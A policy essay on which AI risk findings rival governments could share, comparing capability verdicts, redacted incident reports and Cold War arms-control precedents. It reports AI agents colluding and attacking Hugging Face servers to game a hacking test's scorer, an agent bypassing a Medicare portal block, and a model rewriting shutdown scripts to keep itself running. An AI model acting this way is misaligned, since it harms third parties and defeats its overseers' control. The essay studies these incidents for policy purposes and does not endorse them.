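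- OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra discovered two unknown flaws while taking it.
- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath.

A reader can also use the ratings to date OpenAI's progress. The company says it released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber, the level below Critical, in February. Seven months later it had a Critical model, Astra. But the levels are so coarse that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came shortly before Astra, had the same High rating as the February model, and a reader can't tell from the ratings alone how much better it was. The thresholds also have no common scale, so the seven months from High to Critical can't be used to predict when the next comparable jump will come.

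OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. A Chinese analyst who knew only that a model was rated Critical could therefore also infer that OpenAI had tightened its internal controls.

Anthropic publishes verdicts on whether its models can help make chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and said that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. It gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. A company can apply CB-1 safeguards as a precaution, so an outsider learns less from that decision than from a finding that the model has the capabilities.

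Anthropic also publishes near misses. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (safety report) that also covers the more restricted Mythos 5, put Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Reporting only "not crossed" would have hidden that uncertainty. Suppose there are eight equally likely capability levels below the threshold, and a near miss means one of the top two. Disclosing the near miss then gives the reader 2 more bits of information. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, notes that CB-2 is about replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Outsiders could examine the evidence for that verdict because Anthropic had published some of it, but a one-line message would give Beijing no evidence to examine.

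These documents also show how Anthropic's models rank against each other. In May, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. In September, it said that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It did so because recent incidents had left it less certain, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold, so a channel limited to pass-or-fail verdicts could not report the change.

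The nearest thing to an official aggregated finding is Britain's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which AISI combines its tests of many models and plots the best result so far in each field. The report says, for instance, that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. This hides most of the individual results but shows how fast the best models are improving, which is what a rival would most like to know. AISI names models when it thinks a warning requires it. It said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

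### What Chinese developers publish

American readers get much less information from Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. As of mid-September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all three of dangerous cyber, biological and loss-of-control capabilities.

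The 3.6 per cent figure counts every release since 2021, which makes the companies look more uniformly secretive than they are. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, counted developers instead and found that five of ten leading ones had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and the companies it found silent may have run tests in private. Some companies outside China also have poor safety practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to the American company xAI and France's Mistral as well as to DeepSeek.

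Some disclosures depend on the Chinese government. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the developer Z.ai published a list of software flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases.

The most detailed Chinese assessment is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, which examines an August version of DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek commissioned the work but, according to Concordia, had no say over the results. The assessment covers all three dangers on SemiAnalysis's list, as well as chemical weapons and manipulation. It found that the model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. For an American reader, that is close to a "not crossed" verdict on Northgate's threshold.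 The model also rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, or 12 per cent with outside guardrails. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognize this kind of test, so the percentages may not reflect what it would do elsewhere.

Concordia AI also monitors the industry as a whole. It headlined an August update in its *AI Safety in China* "multiple models cross key threshold". Beijing could send Washington this kind of aggregated finding, though this one was already public.

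American officials don't have to rely on any of these reports when a Chinese company publishes its model's weights, because they can download the model and test it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and found that it was about eight months behind, while the company's own choice of tests had suggested about two. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the American leaders at offensive cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

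### What a private exchange would add

The value of a private verdict therefore depends mainly on whether the recipient can already get hold of the model.

| Model | What the other side can already learn | What a private verdict would add |
|---|---|---|
| Released American model | The company's published results, and tests through ordinary access | Little, unless safeguards hide the full ability |
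| Unreleased American model | Whatever the company announces | Possibly a full bit, before the public hears |
| Chinese model with public weights | Almost anything a laboratory can test | Very little |
| Unreleased Chinese model | Rumours, intelligence and guesses from earlier models | Possibly a full bit, with few public results to compare it with |

Chinese researchers can test at least some American models, since Concordia compared DeepSeek's with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot measure every capability that way. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, and that its cyber scores came from a less restricted version available to selected defenders. A Chinese laboratory with an ordinary account would therefore see weaker hacking ability than OpenAI's own evaluators did. The published pass-or-fail result provides the missing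 information here, but if a smaller developer did not publish one, Beijing could be left with a misleadingly low estimate.

A private exchange could add most when a model is unreleased, but Astra shows that the gain may be short-lived. OpenAI announced its doubts within a day, so if it had told Washington that night and Washington had called Beijing at once, Chinese officials would have had a few hours' notice. The next company may not be as quick. If Northgate kept its model for internal use and said nothing for six months, sharing a pass-or-fail result privately would give Beijing six months to check its water utilities. The Chinese military would also learn, six months early, that an American company had a model that could break into those utilities.

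A pass-or-fail result from Beijing on an unreleased Chinese model would probably be worth more to Washington than an equally surprising American result would be to Beijing, because American officials have so little other information about a Chinese model before its weights are released. CAISI estimates that Chinese models usually trail the leading American ones, so the result would rarely alert Washington to a new ability. It would tell American officials that another developer was about to make an existing ability available to the public, possibly in a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

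## What a redacted incident report reveals, and what it still teaches

An incident summary reveals more to a rival than a verdict does, because it has to explain what happened, to whom and why. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far. OpenAI published a short notice, corrected it a week later and then issued a long technical report. Outside investigators and Hugging Face published their own accounts. Comparing these accounts shows what each extra detail gives away and what a safety team in another country could learn from it.

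### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had an exercise that was probably impossible. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them.

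The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July. The company went public on 21 July.

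In that first notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents could already produce an answer to any exercise and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would check whether they had cheated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

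### Three notices to a rival

Suppose Washington had decided to tell Beijing about the incident in late August, once the investigators had finished. It could have sent any of these three notices, though even the full one omits how the agents got in.

| Field | Full | Moderate | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Began 8 July; peaked 11–13 July; developer traced it on 20 July | July 2026 | Mid-2026 |
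| Type of model | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; about 5% of the agents ran on Sol itself | One unreleased and one released American model | An advanced AI model |
| Number of agents | About 700 attackers among 1,200 in contact | Several hundred | More than one |
| Target | Hugging Face | A platform that hosts AI models | An outside company |
| Harm | Commands run on 41 servers; four private code repositories copied | Some private data taken | Unauthorized access |
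| Cause | Impossible exercises, reduced safeguards, cheating that training had rewarded, missed warnings | Agents tried to cheat on a hacking test | Agents left a test environment |
| Remedy | Model locked away, training delayed, tests better isolated, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning | Better isolation and monitoring | Contained |

The exact dates show that OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked another company, which would interest a foreign intelligence service that wanted to break into OpenAI. But a Chinese company that keeps data on Hugging Face would need those dates to search its records for signs of trouble, while everyone else needs only the month.

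The **type of model** field reveals the most about capability. OpenAI's first notice mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reader in Beijing could have concluded that a stronger product was coming. A week later OpenAI explained that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and in August it added that the prototype was comparable in scale to Sol. Chinese engineers could infer that OpenAI had made a model better at hacking without making it much larger, and they might look harder at training methods. But a notice that mentioned only "an advanced AI model" would hide that a model already on sale was used in the attack. Beijing would want to know that, even though Sol was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

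**Number of agents.** A rival could use the exact numbers to estimate how much computing power OpenAI devotes to a test. The approximate number matters more for safety. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. A Chinese laboratory would miss this if it heard only of "more than one" agent, but "several hundred" conveys the scale and reveals little else.

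**Target.** Removing the name Hugging Face would protect nobody, because the company had already announced the break-in and few other platforms fit the remaining description. An editor has to consider the fields together, since a month and a type of business can identify a victim as surely as a name. Leaving out the target altogether would hide the incident better, but Chinese developers who use the platform would have no reason to check their accounts.

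**Harm.** The phrase "unauthorized access" in the minimal notice could describe anything from a nuisance to an emergency. To judge how serious the incident was, a recipient needs to know whether anyone lost data, whether essential services stopped and whether the intruder still has access. Washington could answer all three questions without disclosing the number of servers and repositories, which an attacker could use to estimate how much was within reach.

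Readers can learn the most from the **cause** field, but it also reveals the most about security. In late June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were exchanging messages, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs like this. A spy would learn that warnings inside OpenAI didn't always reach the people who could act on them. A Chinese safety team could learn to stop a test as soon as agents start contacting each other without permission. Washington could pass on that advice without mentioning OpenAI's mistake.

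The figures behind the cause also reveal a test score. OpenAI disclosed that none of its models had answered 198 of the 898 exercises correctly, and that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed came from those 198. A rival can subtract to find that OpenAI's models had between them answered the other 700, or 78 per cent. This is a poor measure of skill, though. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 exercises, well above the 198 that no model had answered, so some of the correct answers presumably came from shortcuts. Washington could have kept the lesson without revealing the score by writing that agents were most likely to cheat on tasks that no model had solved.

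OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. It found that complex cheating became more common during one training run, which rewarded it. OpenAI believes that agents began contacting each other without permission because it had trained some of them to work in teams. These findings reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models, but hardly enough to copy one. They could help another laboratory avoid a similar accident, so the moderate notice is wrong to leave them out.

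**Remedy.** A list of repairs reveals former weaknesses, and disclosing that OpenAI had delayed some training would help a rival guess its schedule. Describing the remedy only as "better isolation and monitoring" reveals neither but teaches little. A recommendation such as giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible would be more useful, and it can be shared without describing OpenAI's systems.

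The best notice would describe the cause in detail and the model only vaguely. Washington would do better to decide how much to disclose in each field than to choose one level of secrecy for the whole document.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI made similar choices in its public report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the agents disobeyed or did what careless instructions allowed. Wijk and colleagues didn't print the instructions either, but they reported that these clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target.

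OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It cut some context on how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property, and the investigators marked the cut. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. These disclosures let a reader trust the redacted report more than one the company had edited alone.

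OpenAI could not control what Hugging Face, the victim, published. Forlini found Hugging Face's report more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from the affected systems. If an incident crosses a border, the state that caused it may redact a detail that the other state already has or that the victim is about to publish.

Even the fullest account may leave the cause uncertain. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the agents' records. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper search for root causes would require running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A rival government is unlikely to get such access. METR also suggests that narrower initial investigations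 could supply basic facts sooner. This would suit an alert, provided the sender marks the cause as provisional.

### The Australian Medicare portal

A government needs different information when an AI agent has entered its own systems. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. After the portal blocked it from some information, the agent found a way around the block and reached files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

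OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. It sent the report to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime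 Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but said the investigation would also examine why the government itself had failed to detect the breach.

The published part of OpenAI's email is only a few sentences long. In it, OpenAI told the agency in general terms how the agent had got in, what it had read, that it had created a small test file, and that the company had found no sign of continuing access. To close the hole and look for damage, Australian officials needed these facts, plus the time of the breach and someone to call. They didn't need the model's name, its test scores or anything about its training.

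The technical detail in the email concerned Australia's server, so OpenAI lost nothing by telling the owner about it. But if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's portal, a warning would let the ministry fix a flaw that American spies might have wanted to use, and some officials in Washington would argue against sending it.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese has promised to make reporting compulsory in a law he plans to introduce next year. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind the plan only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and sets no start date.

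The Hugging Face case suggests that the affected side should be able to ask questions too. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. A channel used only for admitting responsibility would have carried no messages until 20 July, but a question from Hugging Face about whether OpenAI was the source might have led OpenAI to its own agents several days earlier.

### When the report contains an unpatched flaw

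The agents in the July incident used several software flaws that the makers did not know about. OpenAI reported the flaws in the software it used to that software's maker so the maker could fix them. Until customers have the fix, details of such a flaw are the only part of an incident report that a recipient could use in an attack the same day.

American officials have a particular reason to worry about telling China about flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules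 probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers could get the reports, and Microsoft relied largely on timing. Neither publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a Chinese attack. Beijing denies that it sponsors hacking, calls the United States the worst offender, and presents the rules as a way to get flaws fixed. The rules do require makers to fix flaws, but Beijing also seems to care about hearing of them early. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose researchers had reported a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software to its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

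The United States also keeps some software flaws for its own use. Under rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and other operations. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The agency kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, and its tool for exploiting that flaw leaked in 2017. Attackers soon used the tool in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

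China compels companies to hand over the flaws they find, while the United States mainly decides what to do about flaws its own agencies hold. But neither government could credibly promise to use a rival's report only for defence, so an incident summary should leave out any unpatched flaw. Readers can still learn the Hugging Face lessons about impossible exercises and ignored alarms without it. If attackers are already using the flaw against Chinese hospitals, Washington might still decide to send China the details, because the attackers have them anyway.

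Even if Washington leaves a software flaw out of its notice, the Chinese government may still learn of it. If the software's maker does business in China, the 2021 rules may oblige it to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days of hearing from OpenAI. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese laboratory would probably need its government's permission to describe one to an American counterpart.

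### Who could be trusted to remove the details?

Aviation has the best-known method of learning from incidents without exposing the people involved. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. Analysts read each report and may phone the person who sent it for more detail. They remove the names, reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block, and add the report to a public database. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within 10 days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

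The FAA first tried to run the scheme itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA had technical knowledge and no power to punish them. The United States and China have no equivalent body, and NASA's editing would also work less well for AI. One pilot's mistake is hard to identify among the tens of thousands of reports filed each year, but anyone who reads that several hundred agents attacked a platform for AI models in July 2026 will think of Hugging Face.

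*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams. It describes each system by its purpose, who reports to whom, the kind of incident, how far the danger had progressed, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. It finds that few systems both promote learning and hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting. Rival states would be discouraged in the same way if either used the other's reports to justify restrictions.

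Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. They cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic employees supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. This fits the Hugging Face case, where the victim knew about the damage and the developer about the cause. But a domestic regulator can collect and compare both accounts and order a company to answer questions, and none of the American industries in the study had to exchange secrets with a hostile state.

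The Traffic Light Protocol needs no intermediary. Cybersecurity teams use it to mark a message with a colour, chosen by the sender, that shows how far recipients may share it. Red restricts the message to the people addressed. Amber lets them share it within their organization and, unless the sender forbids it, with the organization's clients. Green allows sharing with the wider professional community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. Washington could mark the full Hugging Face notice amber so that China's AI safety officials could discuss it within their organization, and the moderate one green so that Chinese developers could learn from it.

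But the protocol removes nothing from a message, and nobody enforces it. It works because a team that leaks loses access to everyone else's warnings. In a channel with two members, Washington could punish a leak only by sending less, and it would probably get less back. It might never find out if a Chinese safety official passed an amber message to the military. Details that would be harmful in military hands therefore need to be removed, even from a labelled message.

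In the July incident, METR and Redwood came closest to NASA's role, because they saw the raw records and could tell the public whether the redactions mattered. Beijing would see two American organizations that had worked at OpenAI's invitation and let it remove what it liked. A Chinese investigator might reassure Beijing but would alarm OpenAI. For nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency does this kind of work, and Wei and Heim note that it runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. AI has no comparable body that both governments accept.

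Without one, each government would have to edit its own reports, and the recipient could not tell whether a cause was left out to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. The sender could at least mark each gap and give the reason, as Wijk and colleagues did. A note such as "Training details withheld for commercial reasons" discloses very little, but Chinese engineers could still learn from it that training had something to do with the accident.

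## What earlier exchanges of limited information between rivals show

Rival governments have exchanged partial, edited information before. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow shared data on nuclear tests, complaints about naval near misses and general advice on locking nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have had emergency telephone lines since 1998. The closest precedent for sharing an AI evaluation result is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, because it limited the explosive yield of each side's nuclear tests, which the other side could not measure well.

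### Under or over 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit had little scientific basis. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, but the defense secretary insisted overnight on 150, which would hardly constrain American weapons.

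An underground explosion shakes the earth, so American seismographs outside the Soviet Union could estimate its size. Analysts averaged the strength of the waves to get a magnitude M, then worked out the yield q in kilotons from

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where A and B came from tests of known size. They needed the correction because hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the shaking, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less. A Soviet bomb therefore looked bigger than an identical American one. The Americans had seen this effect on their own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

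To remedy this, the treaty called for each government to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that analysts could work out the correction. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off, and the two sides did not exchange data until June 1988.

Meanwhile, US Air Force analysts reported Soviet tests well over the limit. Their scientific advisers conceded in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the evidence suggested, to avoid missing a real violation. If, for example, the rock made Soviet tests look 2.25 times their true size, half the correction on a logarithmic scale would still leave them looking 1.5 times their true size. A legal test of 120 kilotons would then be estimated at 180. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

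Van der Vink and Paine blame the trouble partly on missing data and partly on officials who opposed a complete ban on testing and found the uncertainty useful. The Pentagon told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring that low was less than 1 in 40, and a government that cheated ran an equal risk of its test measuring 600. Paine worked for an environmental group that was helping to develop seismic monitoring, so their account of the officials' motives should be treated with some caution, though a former Pentagon official said much the same soon after leaving office.

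The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) was more favorable to the administration. It concluded that the United States had reason enough to negotiate stricter checks because it could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. It also ruled out any major Soviet violation but left open whether there had been a few slight ones.

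Results near a limit are hard to interpret even with good instruments. Lamb (1988) points out in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that if a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of all unbiased estimates will be above it. The two governments had foreseen part of this problem and agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Northgate's margin of error also reaches down to its threshold, so governments that exchange verdicts might want to allow "too close to call" as an answer.

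### The dispute over intrusive measurement

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site itself, with a system called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about 10 metres from the bomb and lower an electric cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, instruments record how fast it shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed. The Soviet government preferred distant seismographs. Lamb's comparison shows what each method could give away:

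| Method | Uncertainty near 150 kilotons | What else the monitors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Seismographs outside the country | A factor of 1.5 to 1.6, or 1.3 once they have data to calibrate the site | Very little about the weapon |
| CORRTEX | A factor of 1.3, by the US government's estimate | How the host prepares a test, and possibly design details |
| Chemical analysis of the debris | Potentially very small, if the monitors know something of the design | How the bomb works and how well it performed |

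A factor of 1.3 means that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between about 115 and 195.

CORRTEX required foreign staff at the test site for about ten weeks before each explosion. They would have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb, and their cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that revealed the bomb's design. Lamb describes how engineers could limit this by building the recorder so that it did not capture the pulse and putting it in a metal cage that blocked stray signals. The information barriers that inspectors later tried on warheads had the same aim.

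In 1987 the two governments asked specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to help settle the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The specialists planned one explosion at each country's test site, and both sides would measure each explosion. The rules ran to 105 pages. Each side also handed over yields and geological data for five past tests, information the Americans had needed since 1976.

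The atmosphere was friendly but guarded. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that Americans in Nevada could not enter the Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and that signs by the Soviet cables warned of deadly force. In the one known breach, Soviet inspectors opened crates that three members of the US team had packed and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the Soviet site. US officials called it a misunderstanding.

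The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988. The Americans had planned for a yield of about 140 kilotons, and distant seismographs gave a similar figure. But both CORRTEX cables gave readings above the 150-kiloton limit, so the method that Washington had promoted as more reliable seemed to show an American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS welcomed the result. Lamb calculated that if CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed, there was about a 1 in 300 chance of getting two readings that high.

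The two presidents signed new rules in June 1990 that allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and CORRTEX measurements of tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate committee expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the visits, and considered it essential to have escorts, baggage searches and devices that limited what the instruments recorded. The first joint meeting to schedule the monitoring took place in February and March 1991, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990, so American inspectors never monitored a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

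American and Chinese evaluators could calibrate their tests much as the 1974 treaty intended. Each government could run the same public model through its own secret test and tell the other the score. If the model got into 10 of Northgate's 40 networks and 20 of 40 in a Chinese test, both sides would know that the Chinese test was easier or that the Chinese evaluators were better at elicitation. This would help them interpret each other's verdicts without seeing each other's prompts or networks. But the Americans also had their own seismic evidence about every large Soviet nuclear test, and Beijing would have no comparable evidence about an AI test that Northgate ran in private.

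### Incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, refrain from simulating attacks and signal what they were about to do. The navies had to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review those incidents.

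The reviews took place in private. Officers brought evidence such as photographs and argued about who had broken which rule. They did not have to explain why a ship was there or say where their submarines were. Little could leak, because both crews had watched the events under discussion. The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the two navies postponed the review but held it later.

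The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement seems to have worked, though the evidence is weaker than the agreement's reputation suggests. The figures usually cited come from US naval officials and show serious incidents falling from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Neither navy published a full record, so outsiders can't check whether the definition of "serious" stayed the same. Relations were also improving in 1972 for other reasons, which may explain some of the decline. Better evidence comes from the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean and their captains mostly followed the agreement's rules.

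The rules did not cover every danger. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Four years later Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. An annual review can clear up a misunderstanding between captains, but it cannot settle a deliberate dispute between their governments.

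The Hugging Face break-in resembles a collision at sea because the attacker and the victim each had records they could compare. If an agent escaped its controls inside a Chinese laboratory and went no further, American officials would have only the Chinese account.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops had physical custody of many of them. His officials wanted Moscow to install locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could also start a war. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. He explained what the locks were for, but not their circuits or how they prevented bypassing.

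China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but did not share the locks.

In a 2024 study of these decisions, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes much of the difference to how complex the technology had become. In 1962 a competent engineer could build a lock after hearing the idea. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal electronics. Teaching another country to build one would have required long contact between weapons designers, who would have learned about each other's bombs. Ding thinks such help depends on trust between the experts on both sides. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in the mid-1990s, but accusations of Chinese spying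 stopped the contacts by the end of the decade.

Complexity is only part of the explanation. American lawyers worried that helping Pakistan might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. That concern can't explain why the United States refused to help China, which the treaty does recognize. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

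McNaughton's speech did no obvious harm to American security. It is harder to say how much good it did, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons.

If Ding is right, advice that fits in a sentence, such as letting AI agents report that a task is impossible, is as easy to share as the idea in McNaughton's speech. Help with elicitation is more like help with the later locks, because Chinese evaluators might need Northgate's engineers to explain their techniques, and the engineers would probably reveal other things in the process.

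### Calls between Washington and Beijing

The American–Soviet hotline of 1963 has a better record than the lines between Washington and Beijing. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a website on military affairs, Washington used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

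Presidents Clinton and Jiang had a direct line from 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake, the two men did not speak for nearly a week. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two militaries had already agreed to consult each other about safety at sea and in the air, but they did not hold a special meeting on the collision until September. China kept the aircraft for three months, including equipment the crew had not managed to destroy, and probably learned far more from it than American officials would have disclosed by phone.

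The American and Chinese defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had also cancelled several military talks the previous August, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

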